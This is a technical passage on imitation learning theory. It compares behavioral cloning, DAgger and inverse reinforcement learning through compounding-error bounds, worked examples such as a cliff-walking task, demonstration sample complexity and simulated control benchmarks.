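Here g(s, π) is the average of g over the actions that π picks in s, and h(s, π_E) is the average of h over the actions that the expert π_E picks. U₁ compares rewards, and f is a candidate reward. U₂ and U₃ compare Q-values. In U₂, g is a candidate for Q^π/T, where Q^π is the learner's Q-function. Dividing by T puts g on the same scale as a one-step reward, since a Q-value can be the sum of as many as T rewards. In U₃, h is a candidate for Q^{π_E}/μ, where Q^{π_E} is the expert's Q-function and the constant μ is the *recoverability* of the problem, the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on.

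The bound for U₁ follows directly from the game, provided that the true reward is among the candidates. If U₁ = ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · U₁ = εT

The bound for U₂ starts from the performance difference lemma. If U₂ = ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_expert[ Σₜ Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ) ] ≤ T · T · U₂ = εT²

One factor of T cancels the averaging over steps, and the other cancels the division of Q^π by T. Behavioral cloning is a special case. Wherever the learner picks the expert's action, the difference in g is zero for every candidate g, and elsewhere it is at most 1. U₂ therefore can't exceed the rate of wrong actions on the expert's states, which recovers the classical bound.

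For U₃, the other form of the lemma gives the gap as a sum over the learner's own states, and each term is at most μ. If U₃ = ε, the loss is at most εμT. Ross and colleagues had already proved this bound for the case where ε is the rate of wrong actions on the learner's states.

| What the learner matches | Whose states | What it needs besides demonstrations | Example | Upper bound | Lower bound |
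|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | both | rollouts | GAIL | εT | εT |
| Q-values | the expert's | nothing | BC | εT² | εT² |
| Q-values | the learner's | rollouts and a queryable expert | DAgger | εμT | εT |

The entries omit constant factors. For example, Swamy and colleagues let rewards range from −1 to 1, which doubles εT and εT². Each bound holds for any algorithm that reduces the corresponding error to ε, and none depends on the number of states. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) analyzed BC and GAIL separately and also concluded that GAIL can reduce compounding errors.

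### Falling off a cliff

Swamy and colleagues use an example called CLIFF to prove the lower bounds. At each step, the learner either walks along the edge of a cliff or steps off. If it steps off, it stays at the bottom for the rest of the episode. It receives a penalty of 1 for stepping off and for every later step at the bottom. The expert never steps off.

Suppose an episode lasts T = 100 steps and a cloned policy has an average error of ε = 0.001 on the expert's states. The error rates over the 100 steps then add up to 0.1, and all of that error can fall on the first step. In that case, the policy leaves the expert's path immediately in 10% of episodes and loses 100 each time, for an average loss of 10, or εT². It still predicts 99.9% of the actions in held-out demonstrations correctly, because it makes no errors in the later states that the expert visits.

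Putting all the error on the first step is the worst case, but spreading it over the episode only cuts the expected loss roughly in half. If the learner instead has a 0.001 chance of making the fatal mistake at every step, and each step after the mistake adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is about 4.8. It still grows with the square of the horizon while ε is small.

Comparing rewards over whole rollouts counts every step spent at the bottom. The policy that steps off in 10% of episodes earns on average 0.1 less reward per step than the expert, so its error U₁ is 0.1, not 0.001. An IRL learner with U₁ = 0.001 could lose at most 0.1 in total reward per episode on average, the same as stepping off on the first step in one episode out of a thousand.

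The lower bounds come from the same calculation, with symbols in place of numbers. If the learner steps off at the start with probability εT, its average action error is ε and its loss is εT². If it steps off with probability ε, its reward error is ε and its loss is εT. Because the upper and lower bounds match, no analysis that uses only the size of U₂ could replace εT² with εT.

### Recoverability and the queryable expert

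Being able to query the expert doesn't improve the guarantee in CLIFF. After a fall, even the expert can't get back up, so μ is 100 and the bound εμT is 10, the same as for BC. DAgger would collect labels for states at the bottom, but no action there makes a difference.

In LOOP, an example that Swamy and colleagues borrow from Ross and colleagues, the learner can recover from a mistake, unlike in CLIFF. The goal is to spend time in state s₁, where the expert goes and stays. One wrong action leads to s₂, which the expert never visits, but one correct action leads back. A cloned policy has no data on s₂ and may choose wrongly there for the rest of the episode, so it can lose as much as it does in CLIFF. With DAgger, the learner's rollouts reach s₂, and the expert labels the action that leads back. Since μ is 1, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 on the states it visits loses at most 0.1.

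| Loss permitted when ε = 0.001 and T = 100 | CLIFF (μ = 100) | LOOP (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BC: Q-values on the expert's states | 10 | 10 |
| DAgger: Q-values on the learner's states | 10 | 0.1 |
| IRL: rewards over the learner's rollouts | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ross and colleagues note that μ stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would have visited. Swamy and colleagues add that μ depends on the candidate rewards as well as on the expert. A car that scrapes a barrier may be back in its lane within two seconds, so μ is small if the candidate rewards depend only on lane position. If one of them also penalizes every step driven with a damaged door, μ is close to T.

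The simplest algorithm that queries an expert in this way is *forward training*, from Ross and Bagnell, which trains a separate policy for each step. To train the policy for step 50, the learner runs its first 49 policies, and the expert says what to do in the states they reach. As Bagnell puts it, each policy is tested exactly as it was trained. If an earlier policy tends to drift left, the later ones learn from the expert how to correct the drift. But a two-minute drive would require 1,200 policies, trained in order. DAgger needs only one policy at a time. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data per round, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of its policies does nearly as well on its own states as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The remaining difference in average error is of order 1/T.

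This doesn't remove the quadratic growth in unrecoverable problems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid it, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query the expert. That result concerns error from a limited number of demonstrations, but the obstacle is the same as in CLIFF, where the expert can't teach the learner to recover from some mistakes because no recovery is possible.

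BC also has a better guarantee on easier problems. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider the case where the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most Cε, and the loss is at most the smaller of εμCT and εT². With C = 5, μ = 1 and the same ε and T as before, the bound drops from 10 to 0.5. No such C exists for CLIFF or LOOP, because each contains a state that the learner can reach but the expert never visits.

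This condition depends on how often the expert visits a state, not just whether it ever does. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that has learned that the best predictor of braking is having braked a moment ago. This rule is usually correct in the demonstrations, but if the car brakes by mistake, following the rule makes it keep braking. It then ends up in situations where it has just braked for no reason far more often than the expert does, so C is large even if the demonstrations contain a few similar situations.

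Many standard test problems do not have this difficulty. Spencer and colleagues found that plain BC gave excellent results on common imitation learning benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues found in 2021 that BC could match the expert on their simulated control tasks with enough data. A policy with low action error can therefore either drive well or make rare mistakes with lasting consequences, and the demonstrations alone may not be enough to tell which.

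### Departing from the expert's action

BC treats every wrong action as equally bad, but some can have much worse consequences than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues use an example called DANTE to show how rollouts reveal this difference. DANTE has three rows, and at each step the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row. The expert always stays in the center row, but the actual goal is only to remain in the top two rows.

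Suppose the learner has already fixed its policies for every step after the first. They all go straight, except the policy for step two, which moves down with probability εT, or 0.1 in the running example. BC chooses the expert's action for the first step and goes straight. In 10% of episodes, the learner drops to the bottom row at step two and stays there, so the expected loss is εT(T − 1), or 9.9.

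MMDP, an IRL algorithm that chooses the policies for later steps first, tests its options for step one by rolling out the policies it has already chosen. In these rollouts, moving up first provides a margin of safety. When the learner moves down at step two, it only drops to the center row, so its loss is zero and it matches the expert's return. By BC's measure, moving up is a serious mistake, because the learner now disagrees with the expert every time at step one, which raises the average action error from 0.001 to 0.011.

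The calculation uses the true reward, under which the top and center rows are equally good. An IRL learner doesn't know that reward, and the expert never visits the top row. Suppose one candidate reward favors only the center row. Under that candidate, moving up falls about 90 short of the expert's return, while going straight falls only about 10 short. A learner that guards against the worst candidate would then go straight, just as BC does. It needs a restricted set of candidates to learn the safer route, such as rewards that distinguish only the bottom row from the other two. Rollouts show the learner where each action leads, but whether it accepts a state the expert never visited depends on which candidates the designer allowed.

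The benefit also depends on the slip at step two being hard to remove. If the learner could also go straight at step two, it would match the expert without the detour. The margin of safety helps a learner that will still make mistakes later.

### Comparing the errors

Putting εT next to εT² makes it look as if IRL is T times better than BC. That comparison assumes the same ε in both bounds, but a single policy generally has a different value for each. The CLIFF policy that steps off in 10% of episodes shows the difference:

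| How the error is measured | Error ε | Multiplied by | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values on the expert's states | 0.001 | T² = 10,000 | 10 |
| Q-values on the learner's states | 0.001 | μT = 10,000 | 10 |
| Rewards over the learner's rollouts | 0.1 | T = 100 | 10 |

All three bounds are exact here. The policy loses 10 however the designer measures its error. The reward error is more useful to the designer because it can't be small while the policy still has a 10% chance of falling. A reward error of 0.1 shows that something is wrong, whereas an action error of 0.001 gives little warning.

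Making the reward error small is a harder training problem, though. BC solves a supervised problem on a fixed set of states. Matching rewards means choosing actions for all T steps together, because each action changes which states come later. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al.) illustrates this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions and 20 steps, BC chooses between two actions at each of 20 states, for 40 options in total. A reward-matching learner has to search among 2²⁰ (about a million) complete paths. The paper concludes that IRL has a tighter bound but a potentially exponentially harder optimization problem. BC is easy to train, but its most harmful mistakes may first appear in deployment, while IRL has to deal with them during training.

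In an unrecoverable problem, the learner's actions also have to become more accurate as the horizon grows. If the learner can make the fatal mistake at any of the 100 steps, keeping its expected loss to 0.1 requires an error rate of at most about one in 50,000 per step, compared with one in 1,000 for the cloned policy. A cloned policy with the same accuracy would do just as well. Swamy and colleagues therefore don't consider reward matching or a queryable expert a general way to avoid quadratic growth in such problems. IRL adds a training signal that becomes stronger when a mistake has lasting consequences, whereas BC gets the same signal from a wrong action on the cliff edge as from a harmless one.

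Adversarial methods also have access to more information than BC. *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (2022) argues that their success over BC, especially with few demonstrations, can be attributed simply to this difference. That is a fair objection to comparing the methods purely as algorithms, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them, since a designer can use the extra information only with a good simulator.

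### Whether IRL avoids compounding errors

Swamy and colleagues (2023) list robustness to compounding errors among the benefits of IRL. They argue that because the learner performs rollouts during training, it can't end up in unexpected states at test time and "will not suffer from compounding errors". Another result in the same paper shows why this is too strong as a general statement.

MMDP and a related algorithm in the paper also perform rollouts, but start them from states in the demonstrations to make the search easier. Swamy and colleagues prove that both can still lose εT². The proof again uses a CLIFF policy that steps off at the start in 10% of episodes. If training rollouts start at a random point along the expert's path, only one in 100 starts at the first step, where the policy goes wrong, so the average training error is 0.001. If every rollout starts where a real episode starts,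 the same policy's error is 0.1, and the bound becomes linear in T again. The guarantee against quadratic growth therefore requires training rollouts to start as episodes will in deployment.

The learner also has to solve the game well. Seeing a fall in a rollout doesn't fix the policy, and an IRL run that stops early can return one that still falls off the cliff. Even a successful run leaves a loss of up to εT. The learner also can't correct failures that don't appear in its rollouts, and rare failures often don't. If a policy falls in 10% of episodes, a batch of 50 rollouts has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one fall. If it falls in 0.1% of episodes, about 95% of such batches contain none.

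The proof of the εT bound assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards, and rollouts can't compensate if it isn't. Suppose the candidates describe the car's speed and distance from other vehicles but not whether it is on the road. The learner could then match the expert on every candidate and still spend time on the shoulder.

Finally, the bound covers performance only in the environment where the rollouts take place. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes the value of interaction to the learner seeing states from the test distribution during training, which happens only if the training environment behaves like the one where the policy will run. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies what a learner can do when the dynamics differ and it has data from both environments but cannot interact with the test environment. If the lane-keeping car trained in a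 simulator with too much tire grip, it would see the wrong states after a sharp turn. It might learn to recover perfectly in simulation and then skid on a wet road, in a state that appeared in neither the expert's demonstrations nor its own rollouts.

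## How many expert demonstrations interaction can save

The bounds εT² and εT apply once a learner has reached an error of ε. They don't specify how many demonstrations that takes, which matters because an expert's time is often the most expensive part of imitation learning. Early experiments suggested that IRL needs far fewer demonstrations than BC. In later theory, the difference is smaller and depends on how much the designer knows about the reward.

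### Early experiments

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with BC on nine simulated control tasks, most of which involve making a jointed figure run. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded its trajectories, keeping only about 50 state-action pairs from each. The scores for two of the tasks, rounded, were:

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
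| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 50 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 25 | 3,400 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,400 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,700 | 10,400 | 9,600 |

On Hopper, GAIL matched the expert with four demonstrations, while BC needed 25 to come close. On Humanoid, BC reached only about 60% of the expert's score with 240 demonstrations. BC did better than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. Ho and Ermon noted that GAIL needed little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment.

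Five years later, Swamy and colleagues found that plain BC matched the expert with 25 demonstrations on standard tasks in PyBullet, another physics simulator. This is compatible with the earlier result, since BC was also close to the expert on Hopper with 25 demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's test was harder for BC because they thinned the data, so 25 demonstrations of 50 pairs each provided only 1,250 training examples. But if BC already solves a task with 25 demonstrations, interaction can't save many.

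### Behavioral cloning with log loss

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether BC needs a number of demonstrations that grows with T², or whether the standard analysis was too pessimistic. They studied BC with the *log loss*, which most practitioners already use. This is the loss from the fork example, −log π(a | s), summed over all demonstrated steps.

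Suppose that the expert never randomizes, that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy (*realizability*), and that the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R. Then with n demonstrations and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Its logarithm grows slowly, so a class of a million policies contributes only 13.8. For an infinite class, such as the policies a neural network can represent, a similar bound uses the number of policies needed to closely approximate every policy in the class.

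If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, while the older bound, R · T · log|Π|/n, grows quadratically. If the only reward is a single point for finishing the task, then R = 1 and the newer bound doesn't depend on the horizon. BC achieves the newer bound without rollouts or expert queries.

This is consistent with the CLIFF example, where the policy that lost 10 points disagreed with the expert on only 0.1% of steps but on 10% of trajectories. The older analysis uses the demonstrations to limit the error per step to about log|Π|/n, then multiplies by T². Foster and colleagues noticed that the same demonstrations give the same limit for the share of trajectories that contain any disagreement, which can be T times larger than the error per step. Enough data to guarantee an error per step of at most 0.1% therefore also guarantees that at most about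 0.1% of trajectories contain a disagreement, and the loss is then at most about 0.1 points instead of 10.

The argument is simplest when every candidate policy is deterministic. If a candidate departs from the expert somewhere along 10% of the expert's trajectories, the chance that 100 demonstrations all miss the difference is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Among a million such policies, about 27 would still go undetected on average, but after 200 demonstrations the expected number falls below 0.001. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy in a class Π that agrees with all n demonstrations disagrees with the expert on a share of trajectories no larger than about log(|Π|/δ)/n. This bound does not depend on the length of the trajectories.

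The next step is to convert the share into a loss. As in Syed and Schapire's argument with two identical cars, the learner and the expert stay in the same states until they first disagree. A disagreement is therefore equally likely whether the expert or the learner is driving, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no loss. An episode with a disagreement loses at most R.

The full proof also covers randomized policies. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy. Minimizing the log loss therefore selects the policy under which the demonstrated trajectories are most probable. Standard maximum likelihood results then bound the *squared Hellinger distance* between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. For a deterministic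 expert, this distance equals, up to a constant factor, the share of trajectories in which the learner and expert disagree at least once.

Foster and colleagues show that BC can also achieve the linear bound by counting wrong actions instead of using log loss, if all the policies are deterministic and training reaches zero error. They argue that log loss is more robust when training stops early, because a remaining error of ε lowers the return by about Rε instead of RTε. Part of that difference arises because their log loss sums the error over a trajectory while their count averages it over the steps, so an ε in the count permits T times as many mistakes per trajectory.

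### Where the quadratic growth remains

The linear bound requires log|Π| to stay the same as episodes get longer. It does if the learner uses one set of parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With 50 states and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, so log|Π| is about 35. If the learner may use a separate rule at each of 100 steps, log|Π| is about 3,500, and the bound is quadratic again. The quadratic lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* applies to this case. A queryable expert can still help if mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for a version of DAgger in which the recoverability μ replaces R, apart from logarithmic factors.

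An expert who randomizes is also harder to imitate. The leading term of the bound becomes

√( σ² · log|Π| / n )

where σ² adds up, over the episode, the expected squared difference between Q for the action the expert happened to take and V for the state. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, choosing between them at random adds nothing to σ². If the random choices have large consequences, σ can be as large as R. With R = T, bringing the loss below a fixed number of points can then take a number of demonstrations proportional to T². Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can query the expert. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant.

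The policy class may also fail to contain the expert's policy, a case with its own theory and its own reasons to interact.

Foster and colleagues tested the main prediction by training BC on episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and the Atari game Beamrider. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every length, so the theory predicts that the gap to the expert should not change with episode length. On Walker2d, the gap was largely independent of length. On Beamrider, it shrank as episodes got longer, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

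The gap did grow in two other tasks, slightly in a small driving game and more in completing strings of nested brackets. The expert for longer bracket strings needed larger network weights, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had become more complex. The theory allows for this through log|Π|, but this result also means that parameter sharing alone does not guarantee a flat curve.

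The experiments were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, and the expert always took its most likely action. The results confirm that quadratic growth is not inevitable for BC, but the experiments didn't test imitation of a human expert whose behavior the network can only approximate. They also don't show that the result depends on log loss, since squared error did about as well on Walker2d and in the driving game.

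### What rollouts cannot tell the learner

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any n and T, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm's expected loss is at least a constant times T/n. This holds even though the expert is deterministic and mistakes are easy to recover from (μ = 1). They conclude that online imitation can't improve on BC in general without further assumptions about the policy class.

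Foster and colleagues use "online imitation" to mean DAgger's kind of access, where each of the n episodes of interaction also takes some of the expert's time. An IRL learner with n demonstrations can run any number of episodes. They treat IRL as a separate setting, in which they expect fewer demonstrations to suffice in some situations but not all. However, they state that the lower bound holds even if the learner knows the dynamics. Such a learner can simulate unlimited rollouts, so the bound applies to IRL too.

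Suppose, for example, that each driving episode takes place on a single day, and the road is icy on one day in 100. The two candidate policies agree on dry roads, but on ice one always keeps left and the other always keeps right. The reward is 1 at each step where the learner does what the expert would do. With n = 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes ice. A learner that has seen no ice has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the reward at all T steps of every icy episode. Its expected loss is 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.01 × T, or about 0.18 · T/n.

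Querying the expert during 100 episodes leaves the same 37% chance of never seeing ice. Even years of practice on ice in a perfect simulator would only show the learner where keeping left and keeping right lead, not which the expert prefers.

This changes if the designer knows that the expert has the same goals on ice as on a dry road, such as staying in the lane and avoiding other cars. The learner can then infer the reward from the dry-road demonstrations and practice in the simulator to learn how to earn it on ice. BC can't use this knowledge, because its training data contain no icy states and it never observes the results of its actions during training.

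The lower bound is compatible with such a saving. It uses only two policies, so it proves that the factor T/n is unavoidable in some problems, but not that the number of demonstrations a learner needs must always grow with log|Π|.

Querying the expert can also save demonstrations in some problems for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but its second action corrects any mistake in the first. DAgger needs only a few episodes because it can learn the correction without learning the first action, while BC has to learn both. In another construction, querying the expert in a state it never visits reveals which policy it is using. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs only a few episodes, but DAgger does not seek it out and does no better than BC.

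### Paying for the dynamics with interaction

The first results on how many demonstrations interaction saves were for problems small enough to list every state in a table. In the formulas below, which omit constants and logarithmic factors, T is the horizon, |S| is the number of states, and Δ is the loss the designer will accept. The total reward of an episode is at most 1. If the policy can differ at every step and the expert is deterministic, BC needs T|S|/Δ demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that knowing the dynamics reduces the dependence on the horizon from T to √T. In 2023, Xu and colleagues achieved the same reduction without knowing the dynamics in advance. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL, learns them through interaction.

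With 50 states, two actions, T = 100 and Δ = 0.1, these formulas give 50,000 demonstrations for BC and 5,000 for MB-TAIL. MB-TAIL also needs T|S|²|A|/Δ² episodes of interaction, which comes to 50 million. The formulas omit constants, so the absolute numbers are unreliable, but the ratio shows how much interaction may be needed to replace an expert's time.

In this example, the number of demonstrations needed also depends heavily on the policy class. If the expert follows one rule at every step, the log-loss bound implies that about 350 demonstrations are enough for BC, again ignoring constants. Sharing parameters across steps then saves more demonstrations than interaction did, without requiring any interaction.

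Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended the analysis to larger problems by treating the unknown reward and the unknown dynamics separately. Their method, MB-AIL, is a dual algorithm that rolls out one episode per round. To find each new policy, it keeps every dynamics model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return under the current reward.

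This choice is deliberately optimistic. If the remaining models predict different outcomes on the left shoulder, the algorithm uses the better prediction and drives there. Either the return is as high as predicted, or the new data rule out the model that predicted it.

Let L_Π, L_F and L_P be the logarithms of the numbers of candidate policies, rewards and dynamics models. The main terms of the bounds for a randomizing expert are:

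| Method | Demonstrations | Episodes of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| BC with log loss | σ² · L_Π / Δ² | none |
| OPT-AIL | L_F / Δ² | T² · d · (L_F + L_Q) / Δ² |
| MB-AIL | σ_E² · L_F / Δ² | σ_max² · d · L_P / Δ² |

OPT-AIL is a 2024 algorithm by Xu and colleagues that learns Q-functions instead of a model of the dynamics. L_Q is the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions. The factor d is roughly the number of different situations the learner has to visit before it can infer from its data what happens in the others, though the definition varies somewhat between algorithms. In the last row, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return and σ_max² is the largest variance of any policy the algorithm might try.

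MB-AIL uses the demonstrations to learn the reward and the interaction mainly to learn the dynamics. BC has to learn the policy, which depends on both, from demonstrations alone. If each combination of a reward and a model has one best policy, there are at most |F| · |P| policies to consider, and L_Π is at most L_F + L_P. Interaction removes the L_P term from the number of demonstrations needed.

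For example, suppose there are 100 candidate rewards and 10¹² candidate models, and each combination leads to a different policy. Then L_F is 4.6, L_P is 27.6 and L_Π is 32.2. If the environment and the policies are all deterministic, BC needs L_Π/Δ demonstrations and MB-AIL needs L_F/Δ, which is seven times fewer. If the expert is deterministic but the traffic is random, BC's bound stays the same, while MB-AIL's becomes σ_E² · L_F/Δ² + L_F/Δ. With the largest possible variance, 0.25, the formulas give:

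| Demonstrations, without constants | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| BC, deterministic expert | 640 | 3,200 |
| MB-AIL, deterministic environment | 92 | 460 |
| MB-AIL, random traffic | 550 | 12,000 |

In random traffic, MB-AIL's advantage is small when Δ is 0.05, and when Δ is 0.01, BC needs about a quarter as many demonstrations as MB-AIL. This is because reward matching has to estimate the expert's average return, and the same driver gets a better return on a quiet day than on a busy one. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating their average to within about 0.01 takes around 2,500 trajectories. BC only has to see which action the expert took in each state, which the traffic doesn't obscure. Li and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difference between the two approaches. The drawback comes from matching rewards rather than from interaction, since a learner with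 a simulator can still run BC.

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds and conclude that MB-AIL needs close to the least interaction possible when demonstrations are scarce. Their lower bound on interaction contains the factor e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, this factor is about two in a billion. Since their other lower bound requires n to grow in proportion to 1/Δ², the conclusion about interaction covers only a narrow range of problems.

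### Tests of model-based adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues compared a neural-network version of MB-AIL with three other methods, giving each 64 demonstrations and averaging over three runs:

| Task | BC | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

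All three interactive methods beat BC on every task. MB-AIL also reached its best performance in fewer environment steps than OPT-AIL, about 60,000 versus 210,000 on Hopper and 90,000 versus 220,000 on Humanoid. This is consistent with a learned model making better use of each rollout.

The size of BC's deficit is harder to interpret because its policy network had 256 units per layer and MB-AIL's was larger. On Humanoid, GAIL reached 27% of the expert's score with 64 demonstrations in this rerun, while in Ho and Ermon's original experiment it matched its expert with 80. The two experiments used different implementations and experts, so the number of demonstrations is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap, and differences in training may have contributed.

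Li and colleagues also tried to test whether rewards are simpler to learn than policies. On Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network only lowered the score from 4,170 to 4,110, while shrinking the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. They take this as support for the claim that L_F is smaller than L_Π. But BC scored 2,697 on the same task with 256 units per layer, so a network of that size can represent a policy that scores well above 705. At least part of the drop must come from the difficulty of training a small network by reinforcement learning.

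### Inverse reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood

A saving in demonstrations could come from the rollouts themselves or from the assumptions about the reward that IRL brings with it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it possible to separate the two. They study IRL with an entropy term of weight β, so that each reward r has exactly one best policy:

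π_r(a | s) = exp( (Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)) / β )

Here Q_r and V_r are the best achievable values under r, including the entropy term. One way to choose r is to solve the IRL game by finding the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable score. The other is maximum likelihood, which is BC with log loss, restricted to the policies π_r.

The two objectives turn out to be almost the same. Q_r(s, a) is the reward r(s, a) plus the average of V_r over the possible next states. Substituting this into the formula for π_r and adding up the steps of one trajectory gives

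−β Σₜ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ) = [ V_r(s₁) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + luck

The left side is β times BC's log loss. The bracketed term is the IRL loss for a fixed starting state, which is the best achievable score minus the reward the expert collected. The *luck* term adds up how much better or worse each next state was than the average over possible next states.

We can check this on the fork example from the training loop, with β = 1. After one update, the weights were +0.5 for L and −0.5 for R. The best achievable score, including entropy, is log(e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.81, and the expert's reward is 0.5, so the IRL loss is 0.31. The learner chose L with probability 0.73, and −log 0.73 is also 0.31.

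Luck averages to zero over all possible trajectories, so the two methods select the same reward given unlimited data. If the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, luck is zero on every trajectory, and the two methods also select the same reward from any finite set of demonstrations. IRL then gets no more information from the demonstrations than BC restricted to the same policies. It still needs rollouts or a model of the environment, but only to work out which policy each reward leads to.

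Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some classes of rewards, interaction gives no improvement over BC. For any class of policies whose log probabilities are bounded, they assign each policy p the reward β log p(a | s). The best policy for that reward is p itself, V_r is zero in every state, and the luck term disappears even if the dynamics are random. IRL with this class of rewards is therefore exactly BC.

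Any saving must then come from a more structured reward class, which rules out policies that BC would have to consider. In the fork example, IRL learned what to do at the unvisited junction X because the weight on L applied to every route that led there. If every turn had its own reward, the demonstrations would not have constrained the turn at X, and IRL would have had no more information about it than BC. On the icy road, the structure was the assumption that the expert wants the same things in all weather.

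The error rates support this conclusion. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL's error falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/√n. With deterministic dynamics and an expert who is optimal for one of these rewards, the error is of order d/n. Foster and colleagues obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for BC with policies built from d features. In both cases the error is a squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions. The imitation gap can still fall as slowly as 1/√n, because an expert who maximizes reward plus an entropy term randomizes.

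IRL and BC differ in how many features they need. Ten might be enough to describe what a highway driver cares about, while directly describing when the driver steers and brakes might take a thousand. IRL would then need about a hundredth as many demonstrations as BC. BC has the advantage if the behavior is simple but no candidate reward explains it, such as a habit of touching the brakes every 30 seconds.

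With random dynamics, the choice of method is less clear. The IRL game is still a convex problem that no-regret methods can solve efficiently, but randomness in the demonstrations can make its estimates less accurate. Maximum likelihood avoids that noise, but its optimization problem is generally not convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work, which is entirely theoretical, leaves open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even in small problems.

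In a small experiment, Li and colleagues varied the structure of the reward directly. An agent had 20 steps to cross a nine-by-nine grid and collect reward in the far corner, and each move went in the intended direction 65% of the time. Both learners had a single expert trajectory. The cloned policy copied the expert's actions in the states on that trajectory and acted at random elsewhere. The interactive learner assigned reward to what the expert had done and practiced using Q-learning.

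When each of the 81 cells had its own reward, the interactive learner did about as well as BC. When neighboring cells had to share a reward, which left as few as nine separate values, it did much better, coming close to the best possible score. Both versions could practice in the same grid, so the improvement came from the restriction on the reward. The restriction happened to suit the task, because being near the rewarded corner is nearly as good as being in it.

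## When the learner cannot reproduce the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behavioral cloning assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Under *misspecification* it does not, so the learner will deviate from the expert somewhere no matter how many demonstrations it has, though training can still affect where. Demonstrations show what the expert does in each situation, but not how much worse a different action would be. A learner can find that out by acting and observing the results.

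*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* divides the imitation gap into three parts. Optimization error comes from an imperfect search within the policy class, and finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error cannot be removed by a better algorithm or more computation.

### Sources of misspecification

A learner may be unable to reproduce the expert because its network is too small to represent the expert's policy, or because its sensors don't provide all the information the expert uses. A human driver understands a traffic officer's hand signals at an intersection, but the car's perception system may not. Engineers often create this second kind of mismatch on purpose when they train walking robots. They first train an expert in simulation using information available only there, then train a second policy to imitate it without that information.

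The learner's body may also differ from the expert's. A humanoid robot can't copy human movements exactly because its limbs and joints are different from a person's. Even when a human records demonstrations by steering a robot of the same model, wear and manufacturing differences can prevent the learner from reproducing the expert's motion exactly.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

Suppose the lane-keeping car meets one traffic officer in each 100-step episode. The officer is equally likely to signal it to stop or wave it through, and the car can't tell the signals apart. Driving on against a stop signal reduces the return by 10 points, while stopping when waved through reduces it by 1.

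| Policy at the intersection | Wrong actions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| always stop | 50% | 0.5 |
| stop half the time | 50% | 2.75 |
| never stop | 50% | 5 |

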